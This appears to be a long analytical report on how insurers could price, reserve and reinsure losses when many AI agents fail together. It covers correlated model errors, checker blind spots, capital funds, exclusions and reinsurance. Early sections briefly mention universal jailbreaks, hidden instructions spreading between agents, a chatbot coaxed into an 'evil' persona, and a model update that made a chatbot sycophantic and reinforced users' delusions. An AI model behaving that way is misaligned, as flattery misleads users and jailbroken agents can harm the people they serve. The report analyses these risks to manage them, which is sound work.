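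Agents from different providers share some weaknesses. Researchers have demonstrated "universal jailbreaks", which get many different models to ignore their safety rules, and hidden instructions that spread from one agent to another. They have also found flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. None of these has yet caused a major loss.

Even without a technical failure, a court can create claims against firms whose agents share no software by ruling that operators must compensate customers for a certain kind of mistake. Diversifying across models would have no effect on this risk. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

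The least understood reason agents fail together is that they react to one another. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then picked up those posts in later conversations, which made the persona easier to bring out. In a similar loop among trading agents, one agent's sale could lower the price and prompt others to sell. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

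A new model can also raise losses even if it has no flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in every major operating system. Attackers with such a model would increase the risk to agents, whichever model those agents run on.

### How many agents share a provider

Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The figure comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). Trout's employer, AIUC, sells insurance against losses from AI agent failures.

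In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 US decision-makers for Menlo and estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business use, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together. These shares approximate spending on connecting software to models rather than deployments, so a provider with high prices looks bigger than its number of agents would suggest.

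Estimates differ on whether concentration is rising. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the same three companies' combined share at 77%, so by Menlo's figures concentration rose during 2025. Langfuse (2025), which makes monitoring software for AI applications, found that it fell from 90% to about 76% in the year to September 2025. The totals are close, but Langfuse put Anthropic's share at 7% and Menlo put it at 40%.

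An insurer can calculate the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider by squaring each provider's share and adding the results. Leaving out the smaller providers, Menlo's figures give 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21², or about 28%, and Langfuse's give about 33%. Either number could be far off for a particular pool, because a pool of coding agents may run almost entirely on one company's models. The insurer should therefore count how many of its own members use each exact model version. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks the share of all agents that rely on the top three providers, so their own figure of 80% is best treated as a rough guide.

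### How alike models err

Agents on different base models can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and 20 models rating how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched. For the multiple-choice questions, the paper measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

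In the set with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points in the larger set and 2.2 in the smaller one. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

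Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each chose a model at random to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants at random instead, that figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably weak enough that good independent judges would also have rejected them, so the gap overstates the effect of shared error. The simulation still shows that firms can make the same decisions even when they choose their models separately.

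Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply because both are right:

κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ).

Here *c*ₒ is how often two models agree, calculated from the probabilities each gives to every answer, and *c*ₑ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of zero means no more agreement than chance. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. More accurate models therefore make fewer errors to insure against, but they are more likely to share the errors they do make.

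Both studies mostly relied on multiple-choice tests, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Follow-ups in 2026 looked at models that judge other work, which is close to what an insurer would use them for. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

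*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average correlation. With nine judges it gives 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed on these questions, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

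Other studies also found that AI judges share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used to train them, and averaged 0.24 between different models, so using different models reduced the shared error but left much of it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized judging model.

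Even one checker's errors tend to cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined automatic grading of groups of eight answers, each group given by a small model to the same mathematical question. Grading errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was near zero for simple formatting problems and as high as 0.69 for answers with a more complex structure. An insurer that samples eight similar payments from one agent may likewise learn little more than it would from two.

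### Two checkers with the same blind spot

Many operators will want a second AI model to check what the first one approved. If each checker misses 20% of faulty payments and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

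where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.6, the result is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. If 100 faulty payments of $10,000 reach the checkers in a quarter, the expected loss rises from $40,000 to $136,000, although each checker is exactly as accurate as before.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
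|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from different families (0.26) and from the same family (0.36). They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Switching to a checker from another family barely helped in their data, although by the formula it should help a little. With one kind of classifier, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

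Accuracy explains much of this, because a checker from another family may share fewer of the first one's errors but make more of its own. In the example, cutting both miss rates from 20% to 15% at a correlation of 0.36 would lower joint misses to 6.8%, compared with 8.2% from changing families. An insurer that gives a premium discount for "two independent checkers" should therefore test the pair on known faults instead of relying on the developers' names.

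An insurer can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if two models accept both, they share an error. An insurer could adapt this by asking two checkers whether a payment matches its invoice and, separately, whether it doesn't. For models' written answers, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. It missed the rest because the models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers didn't contradict each other.

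### From test errors to money losses

An insurer can't use these correlations directly in a model of claims, because the experiments give every model the same questions, whereas agents in different firms handle different invoices. If 1,000 identical agents all misread the same rare type of invoice, their errors on a test would be perfectly correlated. But if each firm receives such an invoice at random, independently of the others, their losses are independent and the pool works as usual. The blind spot becomes a common shock when the same input reaches many firms, for example because a large supplier changes its invoice layout or because a fraudster who has found the blind spot deliberately sends that input to all of them.

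Two models that never make the same mistake will still fail together if the cloud service they both run on goes down.

Test scores also don't measure the amounts at stake. Suppose two agents make the same error on a $10,000 payment, but one needs a clerk's approval for payments above $1,000 and the other can send the money on its own. If the clerk catches the error, only the second agent's error leads to a claim, though both would count as failures on a test.

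Insured losses are also much rarer than test errors, which makes small correlations important. If two agents each have a 1% chance of a loss per quarter and their losses are independent, both will have a loss in the same quarter about once in 10,000 quarters. A correlation of 0.05 raises this to about once in 1,700. An insurer would need a very large number of claims to detect a correlation that small.

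Even an exact correlation wouldn't settle how many agents fail together. Compare two pools of 1,000 agents:

- In the first, the chance of a loss alternates at random between 0% and 2%, each in half of all quarters. Claims are either zero or about 20.
- In the second, losses are independent at about 1% in almost every quarter, but once in 10,000 quarters all 1,000 agents fail.

In both pools, each agent has a 1% chance of a loss on average, and the correlation between two agents' losses is about 0.01. The first pool will rarely have more than 35 claims in a quarter, but the second could have 1,000. Because the pools need such different reserves, an insurer must know the cause of the correlation as well as its size.

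No published study appears to have measured how financial losses correlate across AI agents. Measuring this would require claims or incident records that include the date, the exact model version and the services involved, and insurers have few such records to share.

### The 2025 update and the 2026 withdrawal

A 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model shows how quickly a provider's change can reach its customers, though it provides no loss data. Trout and colleagues recount that OpenAI made the model more agreeable, users found it sycophantic and it reinforced their delusions, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. An insurer watching for outages or software errors would not have detected the problem, because the model kept running and OpenAI had made it more agreeable on purpose.

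A week of flattery from a chatbot may cause little financial damage, but a bookkeeping agent that has become too agreeable might approve a doubtful payment because the person asking insists. If the agent handles 100 payments a day and the provider takes a week to fix the problem, it will have handled 700 in that time. The resulting claims would come from different firms on different days, so an insurer might take some time to connect them.

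The second event was the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, the company received a US export control order barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

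No new fault had appeared in the models, and customers had no time to prepare. An order aimed at foreign users also cut off American users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a similar order might stop only some of the agents in a pool.

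The suspension was a mild test of joint loss, however. Anthropic had released the models only that week, and Mythos 5 only to selected partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Few businesses could have come to depend on them. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Fortune (2026) describes as less powerful. An order against a model that firms had used for a year, or against all of one provider's models, would have been a much harder test.

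The number of claims also depends on the type of loss covered. An agent that stops working may delay payroll or miss a deadline, but it doesn't send $10,000 to the wrong account. A policy that covers only mistaken actions would pay nothing for the interruption, though operators might still file claims if they rushed to move their agents to a model they hadn't tested for the job.

Leung and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated the day of the withdrawal, argue that the failure of a shared model is harder to insure than a hurricane, because a hurricane is an outside event with a measurable strength, while a model's behaviour may worsen with no clear starting point or scale. That describes the GPT-4o update well. They also give regulatory action as an example, but the withdrawal fits less well because the order had an exact time and was publicly announced. It still lacked a measure of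 severity, since the number of disabled models is a poor guide to customers' losses. Leung and colleagues found no product in the public material they reviewed that covers losses from a shared model across many insurers' customers.

### Reasons to expect less correlation

There are reasonable grounds to expect joint failures to be smaller than the market shares suggest, and Trout and colleagues give some of them. Providers offer several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a "hot backup", a connection to another provider that is ready to take over. Developers also replace much of the technology every few months, so claims from a hidden flaw have less time to build up than asbestos claims did. So far, researchers have found most of the serious vulnerabilities before criminals exploited them widely.

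Backups are a strong argument when a provider fails visibly, but Trout and colleagues give no figure for how many agents have one, and a backup may be overloaded when everyone needs it. If a provider with 40% of the market went down and its customers moved to rivals with 27% and 21% in proportion to their size, demand on those rivals would suddenly rise by 83%. Trout and colleagues note that model providers don't yet have the cloud companies' record of staying online under stress. A backup also doesn't help with a flawed update, because the model still answers and the software gets no signal to switch.

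A bad update to one model family introduces a fault that the other families don't have, so a pool spread across four families would avoid most of the losses, even if the families share many blind spots. The experiments suggest that diversity helps much less against an attack that exploits an old blind spot.

Fast patching limits how long a joint failure lasts, but it can't undo payments that agents have already made, and software that acts in seconds can do a lot in a week. Each patch also reaches many agents at once, so frequent updates reduce some of the risk from old, hidden flaws but create more chances to introduce a new one.

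The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a major joint failure were 1% per quarter, as in the opening example, there would still be an 89% chance of going three years without one.

On balance, an event that makes all 1,000 agents in a mixed pool fail together seems unlikely, but treating them as independent would be a worse mistake. An insurer can get a rough estimate for each cause by multiplying:

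claims = members × share affected × share without working protection × share that then lose money.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 agents use one provider's model, and a quarter of those have no working backup. If the model goes down and half of the 100 agents left without one cause a loss, the pool receives 50 claims, five times its usual number. If the provider instead issues a flawed update that no backup catches, all 400 agents are affected, and the pool receives 200 claims if half of them cause a loss. The insurer can count the 400 from its own records. The quarter and the half are assumptions, but the insurer could measure the share with working backups by having operators switch to them in a drill.

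## Setting capital, limits and reserves for a shared failure

An insurer that expects many of its members to fail together has to decide how much money to hold and what to promise if that money isn't enough. Adding members doesn't solve the problem, because part of the risk won't shrink as the pool grows.

### The part of the risk that pooling leaves

Suppose the 1,000 agents from the earlier example, each with a 1% chance per quarter of causing a $10,000 loss, all run on one base model. In 1% of quarters, a fault in the model gives every agent a 50% chance of causing a loss. In the other 99%, each agent has an independent 0.505% chance, which keeps the average at 1% and the fair premium at $100.

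Let *q* be the chance of a shock, μ₁ the expected loss per member in a shock quarter ($5,000) and μ₀ the expected loss in a normal one ($50.50). In a very large pool, the law of large numbers still works within each kind of quarter, so the average loss per member is almost exactly μ₁ or μ₀. The overall mean lies (1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀) below the first and *q*(μ₁ − μ₀) above the second. Squaring these distances and weighting them by their probabilities gives the variance:

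*q*(1 − *q*)²(μ₁ − μ₀)² + (1 − *q*)*q*²(μ₁ − μ₀)² = *q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

A pool of *N* members also has some ordinary random variation within each kind of quarter. Xu and colleagues prove that the two parts simply add up:

Var(average loss) = [(1 − *q*)σ₀² + *q*σ₁²] / *N* + *q*(1 − *q*)(μ₁ − μ₀)²,

where σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of one member's loss in normal and shock quarters. The first term shrinks as the pool grows, but the second doesn't contain *N* at all. In the example, the standard deviation of the average loss is $493 with 1,000 members and $492 with a million. If losses were independent, it would fall from $31 to $1.

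These numbers imply a correlation of about 0.25 between any two members' losses, which is an assumption and not a measurement.

Xu and colleagues also show that if the pool holds less than μ₁ per member by any fixed margin, its chance of running out of money in a quarter approaches at least *q* as membership grows. A pool with $4,000 per member would therefore fail in about 1% of quarters, whether it had a thousand members or a million.

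### What full cover costs

In half of all shocks, 500 or fewer agents fail. A $5 million fund is therefore enough in 99.5% of quarters, which are the 99% without a shock and half of the 1% with one. With independent losses, the same level of safety required $190,000.

A fund of $130,000 is enough in 98.9% of quarters. Adding another $4 million would barely raise that figure, because the pool would still run out in every shock.

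Whoever provides the $5 million will want a return on it. At 8% a year, that return costs $100,000 a quarter, as much as all the fair premiums together, so each member would have to pay about $200. The cautious operator from the earlier examples, with $20,000 and a 1% chance of a loss, would pay at most $138. If the fund earned 4% in safe investments, the price would fall to $150, still too high. Full cover becomes affordable only if capital costs the members about 3% a year or less.

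If the pool tried to save the money itself instead, it would need about 25 years to reach $5 million, and there is a 63% chance that a shock would come first. In a normal quarter it collects $100,000 and pays out about $50,500, which leaves $49,500 to put aside. An insurer that earns a 50% margin year after year will also face pressure to pay dividends or cut prices instead of saving, and a rival that ignores shocks could sell the same policy for $51.

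Raising premiums builds a cushion against losses but leaves fewer tasks worth insuring. Xu and colleagues simulated portfolios in which premiums had to cover one period's claims and costs without outside capital. Premiums were sufficient in 23.8% of portfolios when they included a modest charge for extreme losses, and in 79.8% when that charge was much larger. But at the larger charge, only 51.5% of tasks were still worth insuring, or 67.5% if the insurer could also order checks before risky steps. The simulation drew each task's chance of failure separately, so a shared shock would make the trade-off worse.

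### Spreading members across base models

Suppose the pool has 250 agents on each of four base models, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a shock each quarter. At least one model then has a shock in about 3.9% of quarters, but usually only one does, which causes about 125 claims instead of 500. The fund needed for 99.5% safety falls to about $1.4 million. Each member's cost drops to $128, which the cautious operator would pay.

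The saving also depends on the time period. European rules require insurers to withstand all but one year in 200, which is stricter than all but one quarter in 200. Over a full year, the four-model pool has about a 1% chance of two shocks, so it would need roughly $2.7 million to meet the annual standard.

Real pools won't divide so evenly. If members chose models roughly as the market does, with 400, 270, 210 and 120 agents on the four models, the pool would need a fund of about $2 million, mostly because of the largest group. Capping membership at 250 per model would reduce the fund to about $1.3 million, but the pool would have to turn away 170 operators, who would then need to switch models or go without cover.

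### Limiting what the pool promises

The insurer can cap what it pays for any one base model instead of turning members away. A cap of $500,000 per model per quarter would never affect ordinary claims in the four-model pool, but after a shock the insurer would pay only about 40% of each loss. Leung and colleagues expect explicit limits on shared losses, and exclusions for provider-wide events, to be among the first signs that insurers are taking base-model failures seriously. They already see something similar in aiSure, a product from the reinsurer Munich Re that backs AI companies' performance guarantees. Its public description includes a limit on each guarantee, prices that rise with use, and regular reporting that could reveal a cluster of failures early. These features limit Munich Re's exposure, but customers still bear any losses above the limits.

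An exclusion goes further, because the pool pays nothing after a provider-wide failure. A fund of $120,000 is then enough for 99.5% of quarters, even with a single base model, but the members bear the whole $5 million loss from such a failure themselves.

Exclusions also create new disputes about what caused a loss. About five agents would have made ordinary mistakes in a shock quarter anyway, and the insurer saves money by attributing those losses to the provider too. After a flawed update like the one in 2025, it may be impossible to tell which losses the update caused. The contract could avoid arguments about causes by counting claims, for example by excluding any quarter in which more than 25 agents on one model version have losses. But then a member with an early loss wouldn't know whether it had cover until the quarter ended.

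The pool can also limit its promise to what its fund can pay and divide the money in proportion to losses. If the fund holds $1 million and claims total $5 million, each claimant receives 20% of its loss, or $2,000 for a $10,000 loss. The pool has to adopt this rule before the shock. If it paid claims in full as they arrived, the first 100 claimants would use up the fund, and agents that can file in seconds would race to be among them. The pool could safely pay 10% of each claim immediately, since that would take $1 million even if all 1,000 members lost $10,000 each. It would have to hold the rest until the deadline for claims had passed.

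The table compares the designs. The cost is the expected payout plus 8% a year on the fund. The next column gives the most an operator with $20,000 would pay for that cover.

| Design | Fund | Cost per member per quarter | Most an operator would pay | Share of a shock loss paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One base model, full cover | $5 million | $200 | $138 | Nearly all |
| Four independent models, full cover | $1.4 million | $128 | $138 | Nearly all |
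| Four independent models, $500,000 cap on each | $560,000 | $81 | $102 | 40% |
| One base model, pro rata | $1 million | $80 | $87 | 20% |
| One base model, shocks excluded | $120,000 | $52 | $69 | None |

With one base model, the exclusion is a better deal for this operator than the pro rata fund. Its value exceeds its cost by $17, compared with $7 for the fund. This operator could survive the loss, so the partial protection is worth less to it than the extra capital costs. An operator with only $12,000, whom a $10,000 loss would nearly ruin, would want the fund to cover about a fifth of a shock. A single pool may therefore need to offer both policies.

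Unlike full cover, partial payment at least leaves members with a strong reason to test updates. If the fund pays 20% of each loss, a member saves $8,000 by avoiding a $10,000 loss.

Members also have to believe the fund will pay. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) finds that when customers know their claims will arrive together, raising a low price can increase demand, presumably because an insurer that charges very little is unlikely to have enough money to pay everyone. The market can then settle in a state where nobody buys or sells cover. A pool could reduce this danger by publishing the size of its fund and the share of a shock loss it would pay.

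### When the four models are not independent

The $1.4 million figure assumes that the four models fail for unrelated reasons, but an event such as a cloud outage could hit all four at once. In the next table, each model's total chance of a shock is still 1%, but part of that chance comes from such an event.

| Chance per quarter that one event hits all four models | Fund for 99.5% safety | Average bill in the worst 0.5% of quarters |
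|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.4 million | $1.6 million |
| 0.4% | $1.4 million | $4.3 million |
| 0.6% | $4.8 million | $5.0 million |

A 99.5% standard doesn't account for the size of the losses in the worst 0.5% of quarters. If the chance of a joint failure is 0.4% a quarter, the pool appears as safe as before, although it now faces a $5 million bill about once in 250 quarters. The required fund more than triples if the chance is 0.6%, and an insurer has no data that could distinguish 0.4% from 0.6%.

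The last column shows expected shortfall, which gives an earlier warning. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies this measure for agents that share a base model. In its model, adding agents cannot reduce expected shortfall per agent below a certain floor. In the one-model pool above, that floor is about $5,000 per member.

Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish between slowing a failure's spread and lowering the floor. Keeping agents apart so that a compromised agent can't infect others slows the spread, but it doesn't lower the floor because every agent already contains the fault. Only preventing the fault or reducing dependence on the shared model lowers the floor. They call their numerical values illustrative and leave calibration to real data as an open problem, so the paper supports the argument about structure but doesn't estimate the floor's size.

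Their work also suggests that *q* may depend on the pool itself. Unlike a bad update, which strikes at random, an attacker chooses a target. If one exploit works on every agent, the amount to steal grows with the number of agents while the effort of developing the exploit stays the same. A larger pool on one model is then a more attractive target, so shocks become more likely as well as larger. Agents that defer to one another can also start to fail together under stress, even if no outside event has hit them all.

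### Why joining a larger pool can make things worse

Suppose four insurers replace the single pool, each covering 250 agents on a different base model with a fund of $500,000. A shock to one model costs about $1.25 million. Alone, each insurer runs out of money in 1% of quarters. If two of them merge, their $1 million still can't pay for a shock to either model, so they fail in about 2% of quarters. If three merge, their $1.5 million can pay for one shock, and they fail in about 0.04% of quarters.

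An insurer that mainly wants to survive would refuse to merge with one other insurer, even though it would gain from merging with two at once. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) call this kind of situation a nondiversification trap in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*. In their more general model, insurers may refuse to sell catastrophe cover or join a reinsurance market even when the market has enough capital to share the risk fully.

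The trap can arise when extreme losses are relatively likely and insurers have limited liability, so their owners can't lose more than they invested. Limited liability matters in the example too. After two insurers merge, customers hit by a shock recover 80% of their losses instead of 40%, but the owners lose their whole investment twice as often. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could get insurers to pool risk. A marketplace where all four insurers sell cover could do this by requiring them to join the pool at the same time.

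A merger that benefits the insurers may still harm everyone else. *Diversification disasters* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2011) shows that financial firms can each benefit from diversifying while society would be better off with less risk sharing and fewer mass collapses. In the example, four separate insurers suffer one failure between them every 25 quarters on average, and the survivors can usually take over the customers. If all four merge, they fail together in about 0.06% of quarters. Merging is worse for society only if the collapse of all four does nearly 70 times as much harm as the failure of one. That is a large multiple, but the harm might reach it if businesses couldn't run their agents without cover and no insurer was left to provide it.

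Giving each base model its own insurer would stop one model's failure from using up money owed to another model's customers. But to be 99.5% safe, each of the four insurers would need $1.25 million, or $5 million in total, compared with $1.4 million for a merged pool. That is a lot of extra capital if the models really are independent. If they usually fail together, merging saves little and separate insurers make more sense. Ibragimov, Walden and Jaffee, in *Equilibrium with Monoline and Multiline Structures*, find that competitive markets serve a few unequal or correlated risks through insurers that each specialize in one class, and many independent risks through insurers that cover several classes.

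All of these calculations cap each loss at $10,000. Without a cap, sharing can raise the risk for every member. Suppose an agent's loss, in units of $10,000, exceeds *x* with probability

P(*X* > *x*) = 1 / (1 + *x*).

Doubling the size of a large loss only halves the chance of exceeding it. Ever larger losses therefore keep adding to the average, which is infinite. An operator on its own has a 10% chance of losing more than $90,000. If two operators with independent losses of this kind split them equally, each has an 11.5% chance of paying more than that. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that, for losses like these, anyone who prefers smaller losses does best by holding a single risk, however cautious they are.

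*Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (Miao, Chen and Li, 2026) extends this result to losses with a common cause, where each loss is a shared factor multiplied by an individual one. For agents, the shared factor could be the severity of a fault in the base model, and the individual factor the amount of money each agent handles. If extreme values of the shared factor are likely enough, a pool needs at least as much money as its members would need separately, at every level of safety. When average losses are finite, sharing makes losses less variable even with a common cause.

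We don't know which case applies to agents. Miao and colleagues list cyber losses among the risks that researchers have modeled with an infinite mean, so agents' losses could plausibly have one too. A policy limit keeps the pool's losses finite, but the operator or its client bears any loss above it. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that people with infinite-mean losses may still benefit from passing them to outsiders who tolerate more risk, even when they gain nothing from sharing them with one another.

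### Estimating the chance of a shock

Every figure so far depends on *q*, and an insurer can learn little about it from a few years without a major joint failure. Even if the chance of one were 22% per quarter, 12 quarters would pass without one about one time in 20. To rule out anything above 1% with the same confidence, an insurer would need 299 quarters without such a failure, or about 75 years. Base models rarely last two years, so the record would cover dozens of different systems.

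With so little data, the estimate mostly reflects what the insurer believed at the start, so two insurers can correctly calculate very different premiums from the same record. One that starts by considering every value of *q* equally likely would estimate 7.1% after 12 quiet quarters and charge $357 for the shock part of the fair premium. Another that starts from 1%, and gives that belief as much weight as 100 quarters of data, would estimate 0.9% and charge $45.

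It isn't even clear what to count, because an update like GPT-4o's in 2025 might cause many claims in a pool of bookkeeping agents and none in a pool of coding agents. Leung and colleagues point out that the probability of a failure is partly assessable because the large providers publish status pages and reports on their failures. But those records are more useful for outages than for subtle changes in behaviour, and they don't include customers' losses.

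An insurer can avoid part of the problem by using scenarios. It might ask whether its fund could pay if half of the agents on its largest base model failed in one week. To answer, it needs a list of members and their policy limits, but not a value for *q*. Trout and colleagues call for many such scenarios for AI, with estimated losses, to guide how much capital insurers hold and how much reinsurance they buy. An insurer can use a scenario to set the size of its fund or the cap for each model, but it still needs a probability to set the premium. It should probably show customers how much the price changes under different guesses.

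### The classical tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner set out criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Leung and colleagues condense them into six and apply them to the failure of a widely used base model. The last column applies the same six criteria to the pool of 1,000 agents.

| Criterion | Leung and colleagues' verdict | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are random | Met | Met |
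| Insurers can assess probability and size | Partly met | Size yes, probability hardly |
| Losses are independent | Not met | Not met with one model, partly met with four |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Not met, because the number of users keeps growing | Met, since 1,000 limits of $10,000 add up to $10 million |
| Both sides can accept the premium | Not met | Not met at $200, met at $128 with four independent models |
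| No intentional acts or moral hazard | Largely met | Doubtful |

The differences come from the pool's choices. It can close its membership and limit each policy, which bounds the largest loss. It can also spread members across models, which can make the premium affordable if the models fail independently. Leung and colleagues argue that no customer would accept a premium that reflected the largest correlated loss. The example supports their claim when all members use a single base model and capital is at 8%, but not when members are spread across four independent models.

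They seem to underestimate moral hazard. They reason that customers don't control how a provider behaves, and customers indeed can't control the fault itself. But operators choose the provider, decide whether to keep a working backup, and can test an update before they let an agent use it on real payments. Full cover for provider failures would give operators less reason to take care over these decisions.

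## Buying reinsurance without passing the risk in a circle

An insurer that can't raise $5 million for a shared failure can pay other insurers to take part of the risk. This helps only if those insurers end up bearing it. In the late 1980s, insurers in London reinsured one another so heavily that large losses came back to firms that thought they had passed them on.

### Two kinds of reinsurance

Under a proportional contract, the reinsurer receives a fixed percentage of the insurer's premiums and pays the same percentage of every loss. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the insurer bears losses up to a retention, and the reinsurer pays any excess, up to a limit. Insurers often buy excess-of-loss cover in layers, each starting where the one below it ends. *Cascading Losses in Reinsurance Networks* (Klages-Mundt and Minca, 2018) describes this as the most common way to reinsure a whole portfolio.

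Proportional and excess-of-loss contracts give an insurer different reasons to be careful. The table compares them for the pool of 1,000 agents on one base model, where a fault in the model causes about 500 claims of $10,000 each. The proportional contract covers half of all losses, and the excess-of-loss contract covers the part of each quarter's losses between $200,000 and $6 million.

| Cost to the insurer | Proportional | Excess of loss |
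|---|---|---|
| One more claim in an ordinary quarter | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| A shared failure that costs $5 million | $2.5 million | $200,000 |
| Extra cost in that failure if the pool had admitted 100 more agents on the same model | $250,000 | Nothing |

Excess-of-loss cover leaves the insurer with a strong incentive to check ordinary claims but none to limit how many members share a base model, unless the reinsurer charges more as that number rises. The reinsurer can restore some of the incentive to limit sharing by making the insurer keep a share of the reinsured layer, which is called co-reinsurance. If the insurer kept 10%, the 100 extra agents would cost it $50,000 in a shared failure.

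To discourage moral hazard, *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (2019) adds the condition that the reinsurer's payment must never rise by more than the loss does. Otherwise, the insurer would profit from letting a loss grow.

### How insurers would ideally share losses

In *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market* (1962), Borch studied how insurers would divide their losses if they could agree on any contract. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) summarizes his main result, which is that every efficient contract amounts to pooling all the losses and dividing the total. A contract is efficient if it can't be changed to help one insurer without hurting another.

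To see why, let *w*ᵢ be the money insurer *i* has left after an outcome, *U*ᵢ the value it places on that money, and *k*ᵢ its weight in the negotiations. If all the insurers agree on the probabilities, an efficient treaty satisfies

*k*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ′(*w*ᵢ) = *k*ⱼ × *U*ⱼ′(*w*ⱼ)

for every pair of insurers in every outcome. If the two sides differed in some outcome, moving a dollar from one insurer to the other in that outcome would raise the weighted total. For cautious insurers, each extra dollar is worth less than the last, so these equations and the total amount of money left determine every *w*ᵢ. It makes no difference which insurer sold the policies that led to the losses.

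Each insurer's share of one more dollar of total loss is its tolerance for risk, −*U*ᵢ′/*U*ᵢ″, divided by the insurers' total tolerance. If three insurers have tolerances in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, they bear $5 million, $3 million and $2 million of an extra $10 million of total loss. Buhlmann and Jewell (1979), in *Optimal Risk Exchanges*, note that in many cases the efficient treaty gives each insurer a fixed share of the total, while in others it resembles cover above a threshold.

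The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so many ways of dividing the losses are efficient. Borch also found that insurers trading at a market price generally won't reach an efficient treaty, so they have to negotiate one. No treaty reduces the total loss, so even ideal sharing can't remove the cost of a fault in a shared base model.

### Three insurers in a ring

A reinsurance contract usually links two insurers, neither of which sees the total exposure. Suppose insurers A, B and C each keep the first $1 million of their losses from any event and buy cover for the next $9 million, A from B, B from C, and C from A. An event then causes $10 million of losses among A's customers.

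1. A owes its customers $10 million and claims $9 million from B.
2. B keeps $1 million of that and claims $8 million from C.
3. C keeps $1 million and claims $7 million from A.
4. A has already used all its cover, so it bears the $7 million itself.

The claims total $34 million for a loss of $10 million. A pays $17 million and recovers $9 million, so it loses $8 million, though it believed it had kept only $1 million.

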